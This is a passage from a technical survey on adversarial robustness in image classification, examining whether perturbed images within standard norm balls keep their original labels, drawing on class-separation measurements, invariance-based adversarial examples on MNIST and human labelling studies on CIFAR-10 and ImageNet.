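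The reply is right about the example. There the attack moves the weak features all the way to the other class, so it isn't clear that the original label remains the true one. But the loss of accuracy on real images still needs an explanation. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 93.8% on clean test images and 0% under a PGD attack of radius 0.031, while an adversarially trained one scored 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network scored 99.8% and 93.5% on its training images, so its robustness carried over poorly to new images. They blame the training methods for this, and report that dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test results.

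Later results support the same conclusion. Stalder and colleagues list a network adversarially trained with 500 million generated images. It is 93.68% accurate on clean images, about the same as the undefended network of 2020. This comparison favours the adversarially trained network, since an undefended network of the same size trained on as much data might be more accurate.

Overlapping balls do not explain the errors either. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses the overlaps between balls around examples of different classes to compute the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given dataset. Where two such balls share a point, no classifier can always be right about both examples. With three equally likely examples of different classes whose balls overlap only in pairs, the best possible robust accuracy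 is one half. If all three balls share a point, it is one third. Adversarially trained networks make many more errors than the overlaps make unavoidable, and the gap is much wider with many classes than with two.

A robust classifier can exist and still be very hard to learn. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that a ReLU network of moderate size can fit separated training data robustly. But for some separated distributions, the network size needed for low robust error on new inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when a hyperplane separates the classes. If the data lie on a surface of k dimensions, the size grows exponentially with k instead. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that, for some separated distributions, the number of examples needed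 for robust learning grows in proportion to the dimension, while the number needed for ordinary learning does not grow. Both are worst-case results, and photographs may be easier.

Park and colleagues show that the theorem's classifier depends heavily on knowing every member of each class. With only the training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image. In ℓ∞, this rule misclassifies about 21% of MNIST test images and 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. (Their table labels these figures "accuracy", but their text describes high error rates.) The classes are separated, but images of the same class can be as much as 1.0 apart, so a test image's nearest neighbour often belongs to another class. The failure of one simple rule doesn't rule out a better one, so this result doesn't establish their conclusion that the trade-off is intrinsic to the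 pixel space.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with added uniform noise. One of their noise limits was 27/255, half the measured separation between classes. They reason that a classifier can in principle avoid losing accuracy to noise within this limit. Training with noise up to 0.01 left clean accuracy about the same, at 91.9% against 91.7%. Training with noise up to 27/255 raised accuracy on test images with equally strong noise from 59.3% to 88.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.1%, even if such a loss is avoidable in principle.

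### What the measured distances leave open

In the theorem, a classifier is robust if it gives every point within distance r of an input that input's label. The proof works whether or not that label is correct for those points, so it cannot establish the assumption that nearby inputs share a label.

Some researchers have nevertheless used the measurements in that way. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate how often a classifier will fail in use, for example in an underwater vehicle. They divide the input space into cells smaller than r and assume that all inputs in a cell share one true label. (They also put r at three to seven times the usual attack radius, a range that Yang and colleagues gave for 2r.)

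To see the problem, suppose the input is a temperature in degrees Celsius and the true label is "frost" below 0 and "no frost" otherwise. The readings from winter nights are −6, −4 and −1, all with frost, and those from summer afternoons are 19, 22 and 25, all without. The closest readings of different classes are 20 degrees apart, so r is 10. A ball of radius 5 around −1 looks safe because 5 is less than r, but it extends to 4, and every temperature in it from 0 upwards wrongly keeps the label "frost". The nearest-class rule puts the boundary at 9. It classifies all six readings correctly and is robust around each, but it wrongly predicts frost at 8 degrees.

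One spring reading of 1 degree would cut the measured distance from 20 to 2. Adding examples can only reduce the minimum or leave it unchanged, so the measured separation is never smaller than the real one. Dong and colleagues see this in two synthetic datasets, where r is 0.0044 for the sparse one and 0.0020 for the dense one. They say that estimates of r are normally imperfect and advise repeating them as new data arrive. On CIFAR-10, Siedel and colleagues included the test images and found the same minimum that Yang and colleagues found without them. This is mildly reassuring, but the training and test images come from the same collection and probably have the same gaps.

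The measurement does give an upper limit on the radius at which the assumption can hold for every image. If the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels are both labelled correctly, the true label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. That change is within 0.106 of at least one of the images, because 0.106 is half the distance between them. The assumption must therefore fail for some image at any radius above 0.106. It could also fail at a smaller radius. If the label changes a tenth of the way along the line, one image is only 0.021 from the change, which is inside the usual ball. The distance between the two images therefore does not establish that the assumption holds below 0.106.

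A control experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that the separation test is easy to pass. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, still more than twice the attack radius in both cases. The theorem therefore also guarantees a perfectly accurate and robust classifier for random labels. At these radii, passing the test mostly shows that a dataset has no near-duplicates. Real labels can pass at larger radii where random labels fail, such as 0.3 on MNIST.

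Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while their measurements are of samples. They argue that any closer pairs of images are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible on those sets. This argument works well for images that arrive by chance but poorly for attacks, because an attacker can choose a point however rare it is.

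Even a perfect measurement of the distribution would not show whether all points in the ball share a label. Suppose the temperature in some place is never between −1 and 19 degrees. The frost and no-frost classes are then 20 degrees apart, but a reading of 3 would still mean no frost, even though it is closer to −1 than to 19. Similarly, people can recognise what an altered image shows even if no camera would ever produce it. Tramèr and colleagues changed MNIST digits by less than half the measured separation, and people read the altered digits differently. Answering the question for CIFAR-10 also requires people to look at the altered images.

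### Medical records, emails and other tables

Curated image datasets are a favourable case for the assumption that nearby inputs share a label. Yang and colleagues remark that some dogs may look like cats, but that the standard datasets mostly leave out such images. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, measured 13 other datasets, mostly tables of records, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Five of them contained identical or nearly identical records with different labels. For each dataset, they calculated the smallest share of records they had to remove to eliminate these conflicts.

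| Dataset | Records | Share removed | Smallest distance afterwards (2r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 6,907 | 32% | 1.00 |
| Credit applicants | 10,459 | 21% | 1.00 |
| Mammography | 961 | 17% | 0.33 |
| Census incomes | 32,561 | 12% | 1.00 |
| Bank marketing, yes/no features | 41,188 | 3% | 1.00 |
| Bank marketing, some numerical features | 41,188 | none | 0.0004 |
| Heart disease | 270 | none | 0.13 |
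| Breast cancer | 683 | none | 0.11 |
| Diabetes | 768 | none | 0.11 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | none | 0.000063 |

In four of the five datasets with conflicts, every feature is a yes/no answer, so the conflicting records are identical. The label-consistency assumption then fails at radius zero, because two defendants can have the same record and different outcomes, and no function of the record can be right about both. The distance of 1.00 after the removals means little, because any two different lists of yes/no answers are 1 apart in ℓ∞.

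The two bank datasets show that separation also depends on how the data is recorded. In the dataset with some numerical features, no records conflict, but the closest pair with different labels is only 0.0004 apart. In the one with only yes/no features, 3% of the records have to be removed.

Three of the four medical datasets have no conflicts, and their classes are 0.11 to 0.13 apart. Each of these three covers only a few hundred patients, and more patients could bring the classes closer together. In the fourth, the mammography dataset, about one in six records has to be removed before the rest are separated.

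The spam data technically pass, but half of the smallest distance between a spam email and a legitimate one is about 0.00003. Moshkovitz and colleagues trained robust decision trees with a radius of 0.05, some 1,600 times as large. At that radius, the balls around some spam and some legitimate emails overlap, so keeping the original labels gives points in the overlap both labels.

Where classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that this error also limits certified accuracy. In one case the calculated limit is 85.72%, about 1.5 percentage points above what the classifier achieved. Calculating such a limit requires an estimate of how the data are distributed between the collected examples, and the distances between those examples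 do not provide one.

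## The case that the ball contains points of other classes

Distances between images cannot settle whether the points around an image keep its label, so Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people read MNIST digits that had been changed within ℓ∞ limits used in robustness tests. The people read many of them as different digits from the originals.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a classifier f can come to disagree with the labelling oracle O near an image x that it classifies correctly. The familiar failure is a sensitivity-based adversarial example, a nearby input x* for which f(x*) ≠ f(x). An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* with three properties:

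1. f(x*) = f(x), so the prediction has not changed;
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is not the garbage class, so people now see a different class that they recognise;
3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

An invariance-based example can exist only if the label-consistency assumption fails somewhere in the ball.

The first work on this idea did not limit the size of the change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards, from outputs to pixels. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards on the mixture. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind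 Spots in Vision Models*, found similar pictures for ordinary networks. They moved from one photograph towards another in small steps that kept the network's confidence nearly constant. One result was plainly a picture of a Scottish terrier, but the network classified it as a goose with high confidence. Adversarially trained networks failed in the same way.

These changes are about as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs, so they aren't evidence about the usual ball. The attack is also trivial without a limit on the size of the change, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. An attacker given an 8 could submit any digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

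*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), the precursor of the 2020 study, uses a synthetic example to show how a test for one failure can miss the other. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each point's label is the sphere it lies on. The classifier measures the length of the first 490 coordinates and ignores the last ten. It is almost perfectly accurate on random test points. But an invariance-based attack can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by stretching only the ten ignored coordinates, and the prediction stays "inner". A typical point has to move about 0.70. On the outer sphere, a sensitivity-based attack can shrink the first 490 coordinates and stretch the other ten, which flips the prediction while the point stays on its sphere. If every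 attacked point must lie on one of the spheres, sensitivity-based attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance-based attacks fail on the outer one.

### Misaligned distances

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any input outside it:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

Any other distance is misaligned. Pixel norms fail this test easily, since two MNIST images of the same digit can be further apart in ℓ∞ than the closest images of different digits. Misalignment has degrees, though. When Park and colleagues gave each test image the label of its nearest training image in ℓ2, the label was right for 96.9% of MNIST and 35.5% of CIFAR-10. (The word also has another use. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*,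 apply it to their finding that networks confidently assign far more inputs to a class than people would. Their measurements do not concern what people see inside the ball.)

When the norm is misaligned around x, training a model to keep its prediction constant within ε of x creates a dilemma about how large ε should be. Let x₂ be the input produced by the smallest change that gives x a different, recognisable label, and let ε*(x) be the size of that change. There can be another input x₁ that has the same label as x but lies further from x than x₂ does, so an ε large enough to include x₁ also includes x₂.

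- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball does not reach x₁, and the model may still get x₁ wrong. It can be too sensitive.
- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, and a model that is constant throughout the ball gives x₂ the wrong label. It is too invariant.

In the earlier frost example, any ball around −1 wide enough to include −6, which has the same label, also includes temperatures above freezing.

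A ball that is too large is the more serious half of the dilemma because it forces errors, while a ball that is too small only fails to rule them out. With a small ball, the model may still classify x₁ correctly, for instance because it trained on a similar image. So the argument proves that keeping predictions constant in a norm ball cannot guarantee agreement with people, and that doing so in an oversized ball prevents it. It does not prove that a small ball does harm. The threshold ε*(x) also differs between images. In their 2019 experiments, Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others, and they warn that one radius may not suit a whole dataset.

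Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance, one that matches human perception and could replace the norm, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, one could keep one labelled example of each class (ten images for MNIST) and give every new image the label of the closest example. This rule never errs, because alignment guarantees that the example from the image's own class is closer than the others. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one could set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same class and to 1 if it does not, and this distance is aligned.

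The lemma excludes only a distance that puts all pairs of inputs in the right order, however far apart they are. A defence needs only some region around each training image where the label stays the same. For nearly every clear photograph, a ball with a radius of one grey level is probably such a region, and finding it doesn't require solving image classification.

### Turning one digit into another

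Experiments can test whether the balls used in practice are too large. Tramèr and colleagues made their altered digits without reference to any particular model, so that the same human labels could be used for every model.

Their program starts from a test digit and a pool of training digits from other classes. It rotates the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%, then picks the version closest to the test digit. For the ℓ∞ examples, the researchers limited the search to target classes that had given convincing results, such as 7 or 4 when the test digit was a 1. The program then moves each pixel of the test digit by at most ε towards its value in the chosen version.

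The researchers made a second set in the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much each one changes. For this set, the program groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses an image generator to score how plausible each result is. The successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The researchers ran each version of the program on 100 random test digits. They also built an image editor that enforces the limit, and one of them used it to alter 50 random test digits by hand.

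An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 leaves room for redrawing because MNIST digits are nearly pure white on black. The editor can add a new stroke of brightness 0.3 and dim an old one from 1 to 0.7. At a limit of 0.4, the new stroke can reach 0.4 and the old one can fall to 0.6, so the two strokes look much more alike.

Forty people each read 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the readers agreed on a label other than the original. The readers were unanimous on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

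| Altered MNIST digits | Share that changed label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, handmade | 88% |

Two of these figures, 55% and 21%, may rest on a looser standard than 70% agreement. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues printed the same figures in a table, but reported in their text that at least 70% of readers agreed on a new label for only 48 and 14 digits out of 100, respectively. They also sorted the digits by plurality vote, which probably explains the higher numbers. Of the 100 automated digits at ℓ∞ 0.3, 74 clearly kept their label.

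Even 14% is a problem for the argument from separation. The radius of 0.3 is smaller than 0.369, half the distance that Yang and colleagues measured between the closest MNIST digits of different classes. Their theorem therefore guarantees that there is a classifier that labels every image in the dataset correctly and gives the same label to every point within 0.3 of that image. By the human readings, this classifier is wrong on 14 to 21 of the 100 automated digits and on about 13 of the 50 handmade ones.

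The measurements do not conflict, because Yang and colleagues compared only digits in the dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered digits. But Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for their MNIST attacks, and neither of these human studies tested digits altered that little.

### How far models agree with the new labels

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several models on the digits whose label had changed. The ABS models, from Schott and colleagues, classify a digit by how well a generative model of each class can reproduce it. Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. The figures are the share of digits on which each model agreed with the human readers.

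| Digits that changed label | Undefended | Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | ABS | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 80% | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 18% | 8% |

Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 when perturbed images keep their original labels. Its labels match people's on 8% of these digits, which lie within the same limit.

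The comparison with the undefended network is less secure than it looks in the table. Only 21 automated digits changed label at 0.3, so 33% is seven images. The undefended network in the 2019 version also scored 0% on the ℓ∞ digits and 54% on the ℓ0 digits, about the same as the defended models. The later study used different scores, for a ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier), so the size of the gap may depend on the choice of undefended network.

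In a more controlled experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers trained networks of one design against PGD at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people on the altered digits less often as the training radius grew, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network. The excess invariance also extended to larger changes than the robustness did. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

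Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained their own MNIST network and tested it on the handmade digits. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised the network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%.

The human readings also imply an upper limit on the robust accuracy of a classifier that always agrees with people. Readers saw a different digit in 26% of the handmade examples at 0.3 and 88% of those at 0.4. If an attack could find these points, such a classifier would score at most about 74% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.4, because the test counts its answer as an error wherever the label kept from the original image is wrong. The network that Tramèr and colleagues trained at 0.4 scored 93% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4 under PGD. Both scores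 are well above the limits, though the limits are rough because they come from only 50 handmade digits.

### A certificate that covers the altered digits

PGD might have missed errors in those networks, but a certified model removes that doubt. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained MNIST networks for which they could calculate, layer by layer, the range of outputs that points in an ℓ∞ ball can produce. If the labelled class's score stays highest throughout that range, this proves that the prediction is the same everywhere in the ball. Unlike randomized smoothing, the method involves no sampling. At a radius of 0.4, their best model either failed this check or misclassified the original image on 12.06% of test digits. Tramèr and colleagues give its certified accuracy as 87%.

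They ran this model on all 100 automated digits at 0.4, including those that had kept their label. It matched the original label 96% of the time and the human readings 63% of the time (they give 60% in their introduction). On the 50 handmade digits, it matched the human readings 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

A model whose prediction never changed would produce almost exactly these figures. People read 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the handmade ones differently from the original, which leaves 63% and 12% that they read the same way. The certificate still proves that the prediction is constant within the ball, but at this radius most of the digits have a point in their ball where that prediction is wrong.

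### Overly robust features

Such a model can still classify ordinary test digits well, which is odd because one would expect a network that is insensitive to the difference between a 3 and a 5 to confuse them.

Part of the answer is that training digits of different classes are far enough apart for a model to keep its prediction constant around each one. But this explains only how the model can fit its training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues' certificate is for test data. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that MNIST must have "overly robust features", which predict the label and survive very large perturbations but are not the ones people use to recognise digits.

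One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, since it depends on the pen and the size of the writing, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 barely affects it, because such a change can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6. The 2019 study has a more extreme case, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Almost no change below 0.5 affects this classifier, but when faint extra strokes turn a 1 into a 4, rounding removes them and leaves the plain 1.

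A toy distribution makes the mechanism exact. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2;
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise;
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are independent Gaussian draws with mean z/√d and variance k.

The true label is the sign of x₁, so no ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5 can alter it. In the real world, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ equals z only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. Collecting a clean dataset removes unusual inputs, which the model represents by reducing k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ equals z about 95% of the time.

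A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ is about 95% accurate on the clean dataset. Because x₂ is always +1 or −1, an attack with a radius of 0.99 cannot change its sign, so the classifier keeps this accuracy when measured against the original labels. But an attacker with that radius can always change the true label by pushing x₁ past zero without changing x₂. The classifier is then wrong on the perturbed version of every input it had classified correctly.

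Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier on this dataset is too sensitive, because it adds up the many weak Gaussian features and an attacker can shift them all slightly. This does not follow from the model as printed. They flip a small share of the labels at random, independently of the features, so x₁ alone still gives the best possible prediction. The claim would require random errors in x₁ itself. The result about x₂ does not depend on this claim.

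In the toy model, the harm should begin once the radius exceeds 0.5. Below that, x₁ is as safe from attack as x₂ and predicts the label better, provided that few labels are wrong, so robust training should prefer it. Above 0.5, the attacker can reverse x₁, and x₂ is the only strong feature left. This fits the failures at 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST, where the ball is large enough for some digits to change. The model does not obviously explain why networks trained at radii below 0.1 were already worse than the undefended one.

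### Rotation, translation and relabelled examples

If overly robust features come from a dataset with too little variation, adding variation should help. In the toy model, randomising x₂ during training would make it useless, so the classifier would have to rely on x₁. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues applied ten random combinations of small rotations and shifts to each training digit, which people agree does not alter the digit. They then added a PGD perturbation to each of the ten versions and trained on the most damaging one.

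The augmented networks matched people's labels for the altered digits more often than networks trained at the same radius without augmentation. Robust accuracy, measured by the kept labels, also became harder to achieve as the radius grew. This is desirable because at large radii the test can count answers as correct that people consider wrong. But augmentation only partly fixed the problem, since networks trained at large radii still matched people's labels less often than the undefended network.

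Rauter and colleagues tried training on invariance-based examples, but the labels from the generating algorithm proved unreliable. When they retrained an undefended network on 500 such digits with the algorithm's labels, its clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten human readers, it was 95.0%. They then mixed the relabelled digits into adversarial training at 0.3, which gave 79% accuracy under PGD and 71% agreement on the handmade digits, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% for adversarial training alone. At one point during the run the figures were 87% and 76%, so the two aims may conflict less than the final result suggests, though choosing that point in hindsight biases the comparison in the method's favour.

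### How much weight MNIST can bear

Tramèr and colleagues concede in a footnote that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models robust to large perturbations, and they predict that the same trade-off will appear on other datasets once such models exist. MNIST's near-binary pixels also make the attack easier, since a stroke at 0.3 is much easier to see on a black background than on fur or foliage.

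The radii are a more serious limitation. The largest effects, 88% of labels changed and 12% agreement, are at a radius of 0.4, close to the 0.5 at which any image can be made uniform grey. Few people would defend the label-consistency assumption at 0.4, although researchers did publish certificates for that radius. The results at 0.3 matter more because it is the standard radius for MNIST, but they are much milder. About three in four digits kept their label at 0.3 even when a person was trying to change it.

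The researchers chose the alterations to change the class, so their success rates don't show whether typical points in the ball belong to another class. This would be a decisive objection if the assumption concerned random noise. But adversarial training and certificates need every point in the ball to keep its label, so one counterexample is enough to show that the assumption fails for an image. The original digits were a random sample, so the rates do estimate how many MNIST images have a counterexample. They are probably underestimates, because a better editor might have succeeded on more digits. They don't show how often PGD lands on such points during training.

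### Small objects in photographs

For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues offer examples instead of a human study. In one ImageNet picture, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible when spread over the whole picture. A model that gives the same label to every picture within an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original therefore misses the pineapple, but one that responds to every change of that size also responds to invisible noise. They argue that the same must happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

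The argument is correct, but its force depends on how small the object is. Suppose that covering an object changes the colour values in a square patch by a root mean square of 0.3. A perturbation of length 19 then covers a patch about 37 pixels wide, or 2.7% of a picture 224 pixels across. Few labels depend on the patches covered at smaller radii, which are about 6 pixels wide at length 3 (the largest ImageNet radius in the certified results above) and a single pixel at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5.

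Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker cannot cover any part of an image, because no pixel value can change by more than about 3% of its range. Changing the class under an ℓ∞ limit takes a faint pattern across the whole image. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, although adversarial training would still label it "frog".

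They attribute a large loss of accuracy to such conflicts. When they raised the radius of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. This is at most weak evidence, because a larger ball makes the network's task harder even if every label in it is right. They consider labels reliable at 8/255 and often wrong at 32/255, but they judged this by inspecting examples themselves, without a panel of readers like the one for MNIST.

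## Do people still see the original class at the usual radius?

If the distances between classes are a good guide to whether nearby images share a label, every altered CIFAR-10 image within 8/255 of the original still shows its original class, and a model that changes its answer is wrong. If photographs behave like MNIST digits, some of those changed answers are right. Researchers can find out only by showing people the altered images and asking what they see. The results depend as much on the network the attack targeted as on the radius.

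### Larger radii and short glimpses

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports two online studies of CIFAR-10 with 99 participants each. Each participant sorted 25 images into the ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, and two groups each saw images altered by a different attack on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Structural similarity is a score for how alike two pictures look in local brightness, contrast and pattern. One attack kept this score high so that the image would still resemble the original, and the other lowered it. Both attacks stayed within the same distance of the original image.

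| Images shown | Correct answers, ℓ2 distance 6 | Correct answers, ℓ∞ limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 91% |
| Attacked, similarity kept high | 89% | 79% |
| Attacked, similarity pushed down | 57% | 36% |

At the same ℓ2 distance, people recognised 89% of one set and 57% of the other, so the norm alone does not determine whether an image keeps its class. The ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is just below 0.106, half the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes. By the separation argument, a classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate and robust at 0.1 if every perturbed image is assumed to keep its original label. But people shown images within 0.1 of an original agreed with that label only about a third of the time.

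But both distances are large. A limit of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit for ℓ2, so they chose 6, which is twelve times the usual test radius of 0.5. They concede that smaller perturbations might not fool people at all. People classified 36% of the images correctly, but their average confidence also fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, so many were probably guessing at an unclear picture rather than seeing a different class.

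In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used larger photographs, from ImageNet. In their main comparison, they altered the photographs by up to 32/255, four times the usual radius. They computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as dog and cat.

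People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on either clean images or control images, which carried the same perturbation upside down. A perturbation of that strength can make any picture harder to read, but the control shows that its match to the particular image mattered too. In another test, with a slightly larger limit of 40/255, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "dog" and "cat" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time, though the bias was significant only among their faster answers.

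Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class, though they based this mostly on their own inspection of the images. If they are right, the true labels did not change, and the experiment shows that people make mistakes when hurried, not that the label-consistency assumption fails. This seems to conflict with the view of Addepalli and colleagues, who thought that perturbations of 32/255 often made CIFAR-10 labels wrong. The two studies used images of different sizes, but they also attacked different kinds of network. Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations on ordinary networks, and later work found that such perturbations have very little effect on people.

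### Attacks computed on robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations computed on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet50. They recruited 119 people online, showed them photographs of 224 by 224 pixels for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in each one. The perturbations had ℓ2 lengths of up to 30 in the main comparison.

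At length 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With perturbations from a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Moving the photograph the same distance towards a real photograph of the target class had no such effect.

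The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that perturbations of length 20 had about the same effect when people viewed the images for 800 milliseconds as for 200, so haste does not explain these results. Loss of image quality doesn't explain them either, because random Gaussian perturbations of length 30 raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%.

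Such a photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so a perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.077, or 20 grey levels. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows a length of at most 12.2, which is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528. The 90% figure therefore comes from perturbations about two and a half times as long as the longest that radius allows. People already chose the target class 10% of the time at a length of about 9, when ordinary mistakes on clean pictures would account for only one or two percent. Even a perturbation of length 9 can exceed the ℓ∞ radius, because an ℓ2 attack may concentrate its changes on a few pixels. Gaziv and colleagues also tried ℓ∞ attacks and thought the pictures looked similarly altered, but they do not report human answers for them.

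This experiment changes how one should read the older evidence. Researchers have long looked at adversarial examples for ordinary networks, seen that the pictures still show a panda or a school bus, and taken this as support for the assumption. But an ordinary network has errors so close to the image that the attack has no need to alter what people see. An attack on a robust network cannot use those errors and more often has to change the object itself. A ball may contain many points of other classes that nobody comes across until the networks become robust. (The relation is not a simple one, since perturbations from a network trained at radius 10 were somewhat less effective on people than those from the network trained at 3.)

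### The images that defeated a robust CIFAR-10 model

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the assumption that nearby inputs share a label at the usual radius of 8/255. Their network, which long led the CIFAR-10 ranking, had 73.71% robust accuracy. It misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, and the researchers asked how people would label those attacked images.

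Three members of the research team labelled every attacked image and marked each answer as high or low confidence. They then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, OpenAI's current model at the time, served as a fourth judge and labelled only the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. The researchers deliberately chose a lenient rule, but they did not accept a single low-confidence human answer because it could be a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

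Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images (about 284, or 2.8% of the test set) deceptive, because the network and a majority of the humans gave the same wrong answer. Some of these show fairly clear features of a bird, deer or dog that are absent from the original. The other invalid images are ambiguous, with no recognisable object of the original class. Both kinds violate the label-consistency assumption if the clean image was readable, but only the deceptive ones clearly show another class.

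So more than a quarter of the network's apparent errors were on images that no longer clearly showed their labelled class. When the researchers removed these 727 images from the test, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only favour the network, because the judges checked only its errors for invalid images and never saw the 7,371 attacked images it classified "correctly". If any of those had come to show another class, the network's answer was wrong but counted as correct, as happened with the MNIST digits.

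The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step PGD attack they used in training, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Adversarial training would label it "horse". This is a single example, and they did not measure how common such images are.

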